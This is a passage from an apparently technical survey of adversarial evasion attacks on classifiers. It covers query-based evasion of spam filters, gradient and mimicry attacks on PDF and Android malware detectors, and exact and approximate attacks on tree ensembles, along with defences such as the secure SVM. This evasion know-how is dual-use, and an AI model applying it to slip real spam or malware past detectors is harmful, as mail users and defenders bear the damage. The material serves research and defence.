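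When every change costs the same, the result has at most twice as many changes as the cheapest disguise. To see why, suppose a spam must lower its score by 6 and the best disguise does so with three words, so at least one of them lowers it by 2 or more. Suppose the attacker's current list has seven words, none of which can go. Without its strongest word, the other six must lower the score by less than 6 in total. Divide those six into three pairs, and at least one pair lowers it by less than 2. The attacker can swap that pair for the strong word from the best disguise and still get through. The search therefore can't stop at seven words, and the same argument rules out any larger number. (The full proof also deals with words that are on both lists.)

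This guarantee doesn't extend to unequal costs. A spammer who minds losing the product's name more than adding "phonology" has to do without it.

### The test on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried the yes-or-no method on their two Hotmail filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, each trained on 500,000 messages with about 290,000 features. The simulated spammer could change only words from one of three fixed lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, starting each run from one spam and one legitimate email.

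| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Most words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 723 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 761 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 759 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 49 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 72 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
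| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 64 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The disguises were much closer to the minimum number of word changes than the theoretical guarantee requires. In every setting, the median disguise changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and no disguise changed more than 1.5 times the minimum. Against naive Bayes, using a short list of common words instead of the whole dictionary added 11 words to the median disguise but cut the number of queries by nine-tenths.

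The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, but the spammer needed far fewer words to get past it. It had more weights of large magnitude, so a few well-chosen words could change a message's score enough for the filter to classify it as legitimate.

These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that could not start because the search found no feature that flipped the label. At this stage the spammer could swap only words in the body of the two emails, and sometimes the other features outweighed all of those words. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

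The filters' 10% false-positive rate probably made evasion look harder than it was. A filter that blocks less legitimate mail has a higher threshold, so spam exceeds it by less. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a 5% rate in their companion study of "good word" attacks, the filters were more vulnerable.

### Good words that work for every message

A spammer would hardly send 261,000 test messages to deliver one spam. In a *good word attack*, the spammer instead looks for a list of words that will help any message through, and then uses it for a whole campaign. Lowd and Meek estimated how many words it would take to get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter:

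| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First helpful words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Spammers who can't query the filter have to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been padding their mail with them. Frequent English words helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Graham-Cumming later summarized the study as showing that random and common words were ineffective against naive Bayes, which is fair for those two methods. A third method worked much better. It chose words that were far more frequent in ordinary English text than in spam, and it produced the lists of 112 and 149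 words.

Those two numbers make guessing look easier than it is, because the spammer would also have to know which collection of text to use. Words from Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the attack needed 735 words. Words from Usenet discussion groups did the reverse. Without feedback, a spammer can't tell which filter is in use.

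A spammer who can see how the filter labels test messages first finds two that differ by one word and get different labels. Both are probably close to the filter's threshold, so the spammer can add dictionary words to the blocked one and keep those that get it through. Finding the strongest words takes many more queries because the spammer has to compare words with each other. Against naive Bayes, this search shortened the word list from 59 words to 29 but took about 59,000 extra test messages.

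Whether querying the filter is worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The spammer also has to use the list before the defender retrains the filter. The good words cut the amount of blocked spam by 62.5% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the list. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on messages containing those words, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The test favoured the defender because the simulated spammer kept drawing on the same 1,000 words, while a real spammer could query the retrained filter and build a new list. Retraining helps if it is faster than the spammer's search, and Lowd and Meek only assumed that it would be.

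### Classifiers with curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear models to classifiers for which either the harmful or the harmless region of feature space is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour has a convex harmless region. A classifier that raises an alarm only when several linear scores all exceed their limits has a convex harmful region.

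Evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than copying it. When one of the classes occupies a convex region, mapping that region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues proved that finding an evasion close to the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many queries, provided that the size of a change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature.

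When the set of inputs a classifier blocks is convex, the attacker can pick a cost $C$ and test inputs that each raise or lower one feature of the original attack by as much as $C$ allows. With $n$ features, there are $2n$ such inputs. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity implies that it also blocks every mixture of them, so no evasion has a cost of $C$ or less, and the attacker tries a higher $C$. If the classifier accepts one, the attacker has an evasion with cost $C$ and tries a lower $C$. Repeating this narrows the range that contains the lowest evasion cost.

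With the 2,568 EMBER2024 malware features, each value of $C$ takes at most 5,136 queries. If the attacker initially knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000, seven values of $C$ are enough to get within 10% of it, for a total of at most 36,000 queries. This assumes every feature can be adjusted freely, which isn't true of real files. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version, but in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are features. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), an earlier version of the work, proves this by showing that for any smaller set of queries, the attacker can't distinguish between two classifiers that give identical answers but share no near-minimum-cost evasion.

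Evading a classifier is much harder when the region it labels harmless is convex. The method for this case samples random points inside the region, and the number of queries grows roughly as $n^5$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 2,568 features, that is about $10^{17}$ queries, before constants and logarithmic factors, so a polynomial guarantee may have no practical value.

The form of the cost function matters just as much. Suppose the attacker's cost is the straight-line distance in feature space, and the harmful region is convex. Nelson and colleagues proved that getting within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum can then require at least

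$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(n-2)/2}$$

queries. To get within a factor of 2, this comes to about 1.3 million for 100 features and more than $10^{62}$ for 1,000.

A defender can't take much comfort from such numbers, because they apply to the hardest classifier of this kind and to an attacker who must come close to the minimum cost. As the previous section explained, an attacker profits from any evasion that costs less than a successful delivery is worth, and many evasions that are far from optimal may meet that condition.

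### Evasion with twenty queries

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) allowed a simulated attacker 20 queries to a malware detector for each malicious Android app. The detector returned only a label each time. The attacker could add code from harmless apps without changing the malicious app's own behaviour. It had learned beforehand, by trial and error on a surrogate model, which code to add and when to query the detector.

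Across seven detectors, three sets of features and every pairing of surrogate and target, the attack evaded detection for 78.8% of apps and used an average of 7.4 queries. When the surrogate differed from the target only in its training data, the success rate was 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries. Every detector had caught all the test apps before the attack.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the thousands of queries in the spam experiments. McFadden and colleagues count only queries to the target, not practice on the surrogate, which the attacker can query without limit. Their attacker also doesn't need to find a near-optimal evasion. Much of the success came from the available code rather than from clever choices. An attacker that chose pieces and moments at random still evaded detection for 59.4% of apps, with 10.4 queries on average.

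McFadden and colleagues attacked research models they had trained themselves. They calculated how each piece of code would change an app's features instead of submitting rebuilt apps to a commercial scanner. The result shows that a tight query limit won't necessarily stop a well-prepared attacker, but it doesn't give a success rate against any particular product.

### What real systems reveal

The theory assumes that the attacker can query any point in feature space as often as necessary, and that the classifier never changes and always returns a truthful label. Security products violate these assumptions in several ways, some of which hinder the attacker much more than others.

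Attackers can get more answers from some products than from others. In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini described access to content filters as "limited" and said that malware detectors offered almost none. Attackers now have more access than that, at least to antivirus software. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly queried 11 commercial antivirus products, averaging about 67 queries per file, and found that what they inferred from the yes-or-no verdicts stayed largely valid for seven months.

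Those products gave no scores, but many attacks rely on them. Without scores, an attacker cannot tell whether a change helped until the label flips. McFadden and colleagues tested two earlier Android attacks designed to follow the target's score. When the target gave only labels and the attacks had to use a surrogate's scores instead, they succeeded on 61.5% and 56.6% of apps, about as often as random choice.

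Querying a classifier can take a long time even when the attacker sees its scores. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests an attack on Windows malware that uses the detector's score and searches through up to six levels of changes, with 40 attempts at each. The search was slow even with 30 copies running in parallel on a local model, and the paper considers much larger searches impractical for a real attacker.

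An attacker can overcome random false answers by repeating queries. If a filter gives the wrong label on a random 10% of queries, an attacker who sends each test message five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The filter also makes these random errors on everyone else's mail. Lowd and Meek also considered adding errors only near the threshold, but suspected that these would help the attacker by showing where the threshold is. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a proof by Vorobeychik and Li that an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any classifier that a defender can efficiently learn. When the defender randomises, the attacker's success depends on the scheme, and more sophisticated schemes may work better than simple random errors.

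Choosing what to query is often harder than getting an answer. In the theory, the attacker can submit any list of numbers, but a real mail filter accepts only emails and a scanner accepts only files. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to find an object with the desired features, perhaps without knowing all the features the detector uses. They also note that queries can reveal the attacker's plans, since a series of slightly altered copies of one spam shows the defender what the spammer is trying to send.

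A label may also come from several programs working together. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes Gmail's malware defences as a sequence of signature checks, models that identify the type of file, and specialised scanners. If such a system blocks an attachment, the sender doesn't learn which part blocked it. But the attacker may not need to find out by querying. Google had published one of the file-type models with the same parameters it used in Gmail, so Nasr and colleagues could study that model directly and needed only a few test emails to check that the two behaved alike. They then considered defences that keep some parameters secret, and listed querying among the attacks that would still be possible.

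## Attacks on linear and kernel classifiers

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how each possible change would affect the score before sending anything. For a linear classifier, finding the best changes takes little more than sorting them by their effect on the score, but for a classifier with a curved boundary, the attacker has to recompute the best direction after every step.

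### Ranking the changes

A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score

$$g(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant, and labels the input harmful if the score is at least 0. Changing feature $i$ by one unit always moves the score by $w_i$, whatever values the other features have. As in the querying attack on linear models, the attacker can therefore rank the features by size of weight per unit of cost, and then work down the list until the score drops below 0.

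The ranking is the same for every input. Only the available changes differ between malicious apps, since an attacker can't add a permission that an app already requests. When features are yes-or-no and all changes are equally hard to make, this method finds the fewest changes possible. If some changes are harder than others, the choice is more complicated, as it was in the attack on naive Bayes.

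When features are numbers, the best change also depends on how the attacker measures its size. Suppose the score is 10 above the threshold and two features have weights 4 and 3. If size means the total amount of change, the best change lowers only the first feature, by 2.5. If size means straight-line distance in feature space, the best change lowers the features by 1.6 and 1.2, a distance of 2. In general, if nothing limits how far a feature can move, the size of the smallest evading change is the gap between the score and the threshold divided by the largest weight in the first case, and by $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ in the second.

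### Following the gradient

When the boundary is curved, the effect of changing a feature depends on the current input. The *gradient* $\nabla g(x)$ lists how fast the score rises with each feature at $x$. A short step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the score fastest.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this into a general attack. It looks for

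$$x^*=\arg\min_x\; g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

where $x^0$ is the original malicious input, $d$ is a distance and $d_{\max}$ is the most change the attacker will accept. Earlier work had the attacker look for the cheapest input with a harmless label. Here the attacker fixes a budget and looks for the lowest score within it, because a defender could catch an input just below the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

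The attack takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step exceeds the budget, the attack moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. The attack ends when the score has almost stopped falling. For features that take only whole numbers, such as the count of a keyword in a file, the attack picks the permitted change that best matches the direction of the gradient step.

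This kind of descent can get stuck. A classifier learns its scores from training examples, so almost nothing constrains the score in regions of feature space that have no examples. An input can move into such a region and stop there while its score is still above the threshold. If the attacker is using a surrogate, even a low score in such a region is weak evidence of how the target will label the input.

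To prevent this, Biggio and colleagues added a second term and minimised

$$F(x)=g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ harmless examples $x_i$ that the attacker has. Examples closer to $x$ contribute more, and $h$ controls how quickly the contribution fades with distance. The whole term estimates how densely harmless examples surround $x$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the score. It is called the *mimicry* term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

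The shape of the decision boundary determines whether an attacker needs the mimicry term. If the boundary encloses the harmful examples, moving away from them in almost any direction will eventually evade the classifier. If it encloses the harmless examples, moving away from known malware can lead to a region without examples that the classifier still labels harmful. In that case, the mimicry term moves the input toward the harmless examples.

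One experiment tested the mimicry term in an attack on a linear support vector machine that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the term, the classifier soon mistook an altered 3 for a 7, although the image barely resembled a 7. With it, the classifier's score fell more slowly, and the image came to look like a mixture of the two digits. The added realism requires more changes to the image, which are unnecessary against a linear classifier but can be worthwhile against one with a curved boundary or one the attacker does not know.

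Biggio and Roli describe a later extension to classifiers with more than two labels, where the attacker can aim for a particular wrong label or accept any wrong label.

### Three gradients

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector, $\nabla g(x)=w$. It is the same at every input, so an attacker can rank the features by weight once and change them in that order.

A support vector machine with a *radial-basis kernel* scores an input by its distance from selected training examples $x_i$:

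$$g(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b$$

$$\nabla g(x)=-2\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}(x-x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one, $\alpha_i$ is the weight the example received in training, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Each step of the attack moves the input away from nearby harmful examples and toward nearby harmless ones. Distant examples have little effect: with $\gamma=1$, an example at distance 3 has about a thousandth of the effect of an equally weighted one at distance 1. The gradient is therefore close to zero far from all the examples, where the attack is most likely to get stuck.

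The third model was a small neural network with one hidden layer of $m$ units. Its output $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}=g(x)\,\big(1-g(x)\big)\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_k\,\delta_k(x)\,\big(1-\delta_k(x)\big)\,v_{ki}$$

where $\delta_k(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ is the weight that the unit gives feature $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the final output gives the unit. The factor $g(1-g)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided, but only about 0.001 when $g=0.999$. If the network is very confident that a file is malicious, a small step hardly changes the output, and the attack stops early.

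### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested all three models as detectors of malicious PDF files. Each feature was the number of times a keyword occurred in the file, and each training set produced about 100 features. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. The researchers randomly split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into equal training and test sets five times. They set each detector's threshold to allow false positives on 0.5% of harmless files.

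An attacker with perfect knowledge used the target's own gradient. An attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of model but had to train a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target.

When the attacker had perfect knowledge and used no mimicry term, adding 5 to 10 keywords made the linear machine misclassify almost every malicious file as benign. The attack repeatedly added the most useful keyword. The radial-basis machine also missed more malicious files as keywords were added, but it resisted better. The neural network seemed much more robust than either, because its gradient was so close to zero for most malicious files that the attack stopped after a few steps.

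With the mimicry term, the attack did worse against the linear machine, because the less direct route used up more of the budget. But it evaded a radial-basis machine with $\gamma=1$ significantly more often than before, and it improved even more against the neural network. Much of the network's apparent robustness had therefore come from a weakness in the attack. An attacker who knows the weights can also avoid the vanishing factor $g(1-g)$ by lowering the total that the network converts into an output between 0 and 1, since the output falls whenever this total does.

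The attack was only slightly less successful when the attacker had limited knowledge of the target. But the test favoured the attacker, because the surrogate's training files came from the same collection as the target's. The false-positive rate, fixed at 0.5%, was also imprecise, because each test set had roughly 250 harmless files and 0.5% of those is about one file.

### PDFrate and the value of inside knowledge

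A year later, Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, a public online service that scored uploaded PDF files. PDFrate used a *random forest*, a kind of tree ensemble, and its score was the percentage of its 1,000 trees that voted "malicious". Its developers had described 135 of its 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt those and found ways to set 35 of them freely and to increase another 33. Some of their attacks used surrogates trained on files from different sources than PDFrate's training data.

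The tests used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data. PDFrate had originally given 97 of them a score of 100%. The attacker knew the features in every test, and in some also knew the training data, the type of model or both. An attacker without the training data had a substitute set of about 10,000 PDF files collected elsewhere.

One attack copied as many features as possible from a harmless file. It tried 30 harmless files and kept the version that scored lowest on the attacker's own model. The other was the gradient attack with the mimicry term. A random forest has no usable gradient, so they ran this attack on a radial-basis support vector machine and relied on transfer. These are the median scores that PDFrate gave the altered files:

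| What the attacker knew | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Copying a harmless file | 42% |
| Features | Gradient attack on a surrogate | 34% |
| Features and type of model | Copying a harmless file | 37% |
| Features and training data | Gradient attack on a surrogate | 29% |
| Features, training data and type of model | Copying a harmless file | 28% |

PDFrate's developers had not published a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, PDFrate would have classified about three-quarters or more of the altered files as harmless in every case except the first.

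Most of the drop came from knowing the features. For the copying attack, knowing the type of model as well lowered the median score by 5 percentage points, and adding the training data lowered it by another 9. The training data also helped the attacker predict the result without uploading trial versions. A local forest trained on the substitute files gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. A local forest trained on PDFrate's own data came within a percentage point of PDFrate's median.

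The gradient attack worked even with a poor surrogate. The surrogate trained on the substitute files correctly labelled only 61% of PDFrate's training files, and guessing would have given 50% because half the files were malicious. Attacking this surrogate still lowered PDFrate's median score to 34%. The mimicry term is a plausible explanation, since an input that resembles real harmless files may pass several different detectors. The attack did not transfer fully, however. It moved every file well onto the harmless side of its surrogate, but about a third of PDFrate's trees typically still classified a file as malicious.

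PDFrate was an easier target than most commercial detectors would be. Its developers had published many of the features and identified one set of training files, and they did not retrain the model that Šrndić and Laskov attacked. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. But Šrndić and Laskov conceded that a defender who knew what to look for could easily spot the changes.

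They also tested a defence that PDFrate's developers had proposed, altering some of the malicious training files as an attacker might. This worked when the real attack matched the simulated one, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack.

### Spreading the weight evenly

A linear classifier is easiest to evade when a few features carry most of the weight, so a defender can harden it by spreading the weight over many features. Suppose an attacker must lower the score by 3 and can change each of five features once. If the weights are 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, changing the first feature is enough. If all five weights are 1, the attacker must change three, although the weights add up to 5 in both cases.

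Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, gave this idea a formal basis. Sort the weights by size, so that $|w_{(1)}|$ is the largest. If an attacker changes $K$ yes-or-no features to turn $x$ into $x'$, the average drop in score per change satisfies

$$\frac{g(x)-g(x')}{K}\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\;\le\;\max_j|w_j|$$

For a fixed total weight, the limit on the right is lowest when all the weights are the same size. In the example, making them the same size reduces the limit from 3 to 1.

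Their *secure SVM* is a support vector machine with a lower and an upper limit on each weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,g(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j^{\text{lb}}\le w_j\le w_j^{\text{ub}}$$

The second term penalises any training example that doesn't score at least 1 on the correct side of the threshold, and the constant $C$ sets how heavy the penalty is. This term matters for security because shrinking every weight in proportion would also shrink the gaps, so the attacker would need just as many changes as before. To keep the gaps wide under the limits on the weights, the machine has to use more features.

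An ordinary support vector machine already discourages large weights through the first term. Demontis and colleagues explain that this protects against small disturbances spread over all the features, while an attacker usually makes large changes to a few of them. Limiting the largest weight protects better against such changes, but it produces a denser model, which relies on many features, some of them redundant.

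The limits can differ between features, so a defender can allow larger weights on features that are hard to change. If the defender sets every lower limit to 0, adding features can never lower the score. But as Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less*, harmless features cannot count in an input's favour in any classifier of this type, and such detectors often perform noticeably worse on unaltered files.

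Weight limits don't apply directly to a kernel machine because its score isn't a weighted sum of the original features. Biggio and colleagues instead suggested drawing the boundary more tightly around the harmless examples. An attacker would then have to imitate real harmless files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must contain a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues expected the tighter boundary to cause more false positives.

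### The Drebin detector

Demontis and colleagues tested the secure SVM on Drebin, an Android malware detector that is itself a linear support vector machine. Drebin examines an app without running it and records details such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. This produced more than a million yes-or-no features, and they kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and harmless apps. They used a collection of 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, training each detector on 30,000 of them and testing it on the rest, and repeated the experiment ten times.

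The attacker worked down the list of weights, adding features that lowered the score and removing ones that raised it. The attacker couldn't remove anything from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, because that might break the app.

At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker with perfect knowledge needed two changes per app to cut ordinary Drebin's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to do the same to the secure SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold gain, but their figures give a factor of 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in ordinary Drebin and 0.5 in the secure SVM, so the most effective single change shifted the secure SVM's score only a fifth as much.

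They also tried an earlier method that evens out the weights by averaging many linear classifiers trained on random parts of the data. Its largest weight was about 1. It detected the most unaltered malware, more than 96%, followed by ordinary Drebin and then the secure SVM. The secure SVM did only slightly worse, partly because the rule they used to choose its limits counted accuracy a hundred times as heavily as robustness. A secure SVM restricted to manifest features, which the attacker could not remove, detected significantly less unaltered malware.

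The attacker mostly added features to evade ordinary Drebin, but did better against the secure SVM by removing them, because the secure SVM had tighter limits on weights that counted in an app's favour than on weights that counted against it. Removing features is harder in practice, since deleting or hiding a function call can easily break an app.

Changes that weren't aimed at the detector reduced detection much less. Demontis and colleagues ran about 1,500 malicious apps through a commercial tool that disguises code to protect it from copying. Detection never fell below 90% at the same false-positive rate, although some of these apps also appeared in the Drebin collection, which may have made them easier to recognise.

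Spreading weights evenly across features gives limited protection, and no training method can remove that limit. An attacker who knows the features but not the model can estimate each weight from how much more often the feature occurs in malware than in harmless apps. This attack needed more changes, but after enough of them the malware had almost the same features as harmless apps. No classifier can separate two groups that have the same features, so the defender would need features that are harder to change.

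All of these targeted attacks altered lists of features, and attacks on the secure SVM with working apps came later. Researchers still use the secure SVM as a benchmark, and it was one of twelve existing detectors that Herzog and colleagues compared with their own. It was also entered in a 2025 competition for robust Android malware detectors, which Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe in *DeepTrust*. Their winning entry, a sequence of neural networks, beat the next-best competitor by up to 266% under attacks on the feature list, while keeping false positives below 1%.

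## Attacks on decision-tree ensembles

The score of a tree ensemble is constant within regions of feature space and jumps between them, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. Other methods still find evasions easily.

### How the votes add up

Each path through a decision tree ends at a *leaf*, which holds the tree's value for the input. For an ensemble of $T$ trees, the score is

$$f(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x)$$

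and the threshold is usually 0.

In a random forest, the training algorithm builds each tree separately, using a random sample of the examples and a random choice of features at each split. In boosting, it builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The common form is *gradient boosting*, but its gradient is used to train the model and does not help an attacker change an input.

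Suppose an ensemble has three trees that make one test each. The first votes +1 for "harmful" if $x_1$ exceeds 0.50, the second if $x_2$ exceeds 0.70, and the third if $x_3$ exceeds 0.20. Otherwise, each votes −1. The input (0.52, 0.75, 0.90) scores +3. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 leaves the score at +3, as does any other small enough change, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. But lowering $x_1$ by 0.02 and $x_2$ by 0.05 flips two votes, so the score becomes −1 and the ensemble labels the input harmless.

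The original input had the highest score this ensemble can give. The score shows how many votes an attacker has to flip, but not how far the features have to move to flip them.

### When a flat score looks like robustness

A weak attack can make a tree ensemble seem much safer than it is. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked boosted trees trained with XGBoost, a widely used program, on phishing web addresses and on network traffic. The attacks could shift each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. These are the classifier's accuracies, averaged over budgets from zero to that limit:

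| Data | No attack | Estimated gradient | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| Network traffic | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% |

The gradient-estimating attack nudges each feature and measures how the output responds. If the nudge crosses none of the trees' thresholds, the output doesn't change, and the attack moves in an essentially random direction. The other attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It used 150 queries per input at each budget. On the phishing data, the gradient attack used 980, and giving it up to ten times as many steps made no difference.

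The experiment was run once on 300 inputs per dataset, and the attacks changed only lists of numbers. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values, so shifting them by a fraction of a standard deviation produces a list that no real web address would have. The experiment is better evidence about how to test tree ensembles than about how often phishers could evade them.

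### Finding the smallest change

Random search can find an evasion without showing whether a much smaller one exists. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph found the smallest evasion exactly in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), although they proved that finding it is hard in the worst case.

The proof uses *3-SAT*, a standard hard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". In the tree version, a feature above 0.5 means "true", and each clause has its own tree. With 13 clauses, for example, each tree gives +1 if its clause is satisfied and −13 if it isn't. A choice that satisfies every clause scores 13, while one that breaks any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the clauses can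 all be true together, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete.

Training algorithms don't build trees to encode logic puzzles, though, and an attacker with a harmless file already knows that some input gets the label "harmless". In practice, the attacker needs to know how close the nearest input with that label is to the malicious file.

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear. Existing software can solve such programs by trying values for some variables and discarding any that can't lead to a better solution than the best found so far.

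In the three-tree example, let $p_i$ be 1 if the altered input is at or below the threshold of tree $i$, and 0 otherwise. Each tree also has two leaf variables, $\ell_i^+$ and $\ell_i^-$, which show whether the input ends at the +1 leaf or the −1 leaf. If the attacker wants the smallest total change, the program is

$$\min\;0.02\,p_1+0.05\,p_2+0.70\,p_3$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i^-=p_i,\qquad \ell_i^-+\ell_i^+=1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{3}(\ell_i^+-\ell_i^-)\le 0$$

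The first two constraints make the leaves consistent with the splits, so that each tree has exactly one active leaf, the one the input reaches. The last, the mislabelling constraint, requires the new score to be 0 or less. At least two of the $p_i$ must then be 1, and the pair with the smallest total is $p_1$ and $p_2$, at 0.07.

Real ensembles often test the same feature several times. If a fourth tree compared $x_1$ with 0.40, the program would need a variable $p_4$ and the constraint $p_4\le p_1$, since a number can't be below 0.40 without also being below 0.50. In a deeper tree, an input may never reach a given split, so the link between splits and leaves becomes

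$$\sum_{\text{leaves on the yes side}}\ell\;\le\;p\;\le\;1-\sum_{\text{leaves on the no side}}\ell$$

The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and moving a feature within an interval doesn't change the score. The attacker therefore never needs to move a feature further than the nearest edge of the chosen interval, so each move has a fixed size, and the solver can add these sizes up.

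The same constraints work for several measures of the size of the change. In the example, the best evasion changes two features ($L_0$). The change is 0.07 in total ($L_1$), 0.054 in straight-line distance ($L_2$) and at most 0.05 in any one feature ($L_\infty$). An attacker can also add rules about valid inputs, such as requiring exactly one of several file-type features to be on.

### A faster approximate search

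An exact solution can take a long time, so Kantchelian and colleagues also designed a search that tries to change few features. At each step, it makes the single change that moves the score furthest toward the opposite label, and it stops when the label flips.

Their method, *symbolic prediction*, finds the best single-feature change by walking through each tree once. It follows every branch that the input could reach if one feature changed, and stops following a branch as soon as reaching it would take a second change. At each leaf it records which feature had to change, to what range of values, and how much the tree's vote moved. Adding these records across the trees gives the best change. The more obvious approach is to try a value on each side of every threshold, which requires running the whole ensemble each time.

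Both running times are polynomial, although the paper calls the improvement exponential. The speedup is roughly proportional to the number of trees, so it is still large for an ensemble of a thousand trees. The search can miss the best evasion because it evaluates changes to one feature at a time, and two changes may help only in combination.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, using 11,876 training images of 784 pixels each. They then took 100 test images that all the models had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would cause a misclassification.

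| Model | Test error | Search for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, two versions | 1.5% each | Exact |
| Model built from 60 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact |
| Radial-basis support vector machine | 0.25% | Approximate |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate |

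The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures. The kernel machine appeared to be the hardest. The neural network and the model built from linear classifiers were about equally robust. Of the two logistic regressions, the one whose training favours a few large weights was much easier to evade. This fits the earlier result that evenly spread weights make a linear classifier harder to evade.

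The paper shows the distances only as box plots. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on boosted trees with the same settings and printed the averages. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. When the attack minimised the total change across all pixels, the smallest evading change averaged 0.721, which is less than turning one pixel from black to white. The average was 0.182 when the attack minimised straight-line distance and 0.064 when it minimised the change to the most altered pixel.

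The ranking is less certain for the kernel machine and the neural network. The search found an evasion for each but couldn't show that it was the smallest, so these models may be easier to evade than they appeared. Gradient attacks on the same kinds of model had stalled on malicious PDFs. The result that trees were easier to evade than the linear models doesn't have this problem, because the solver found the smallest evasion for both.

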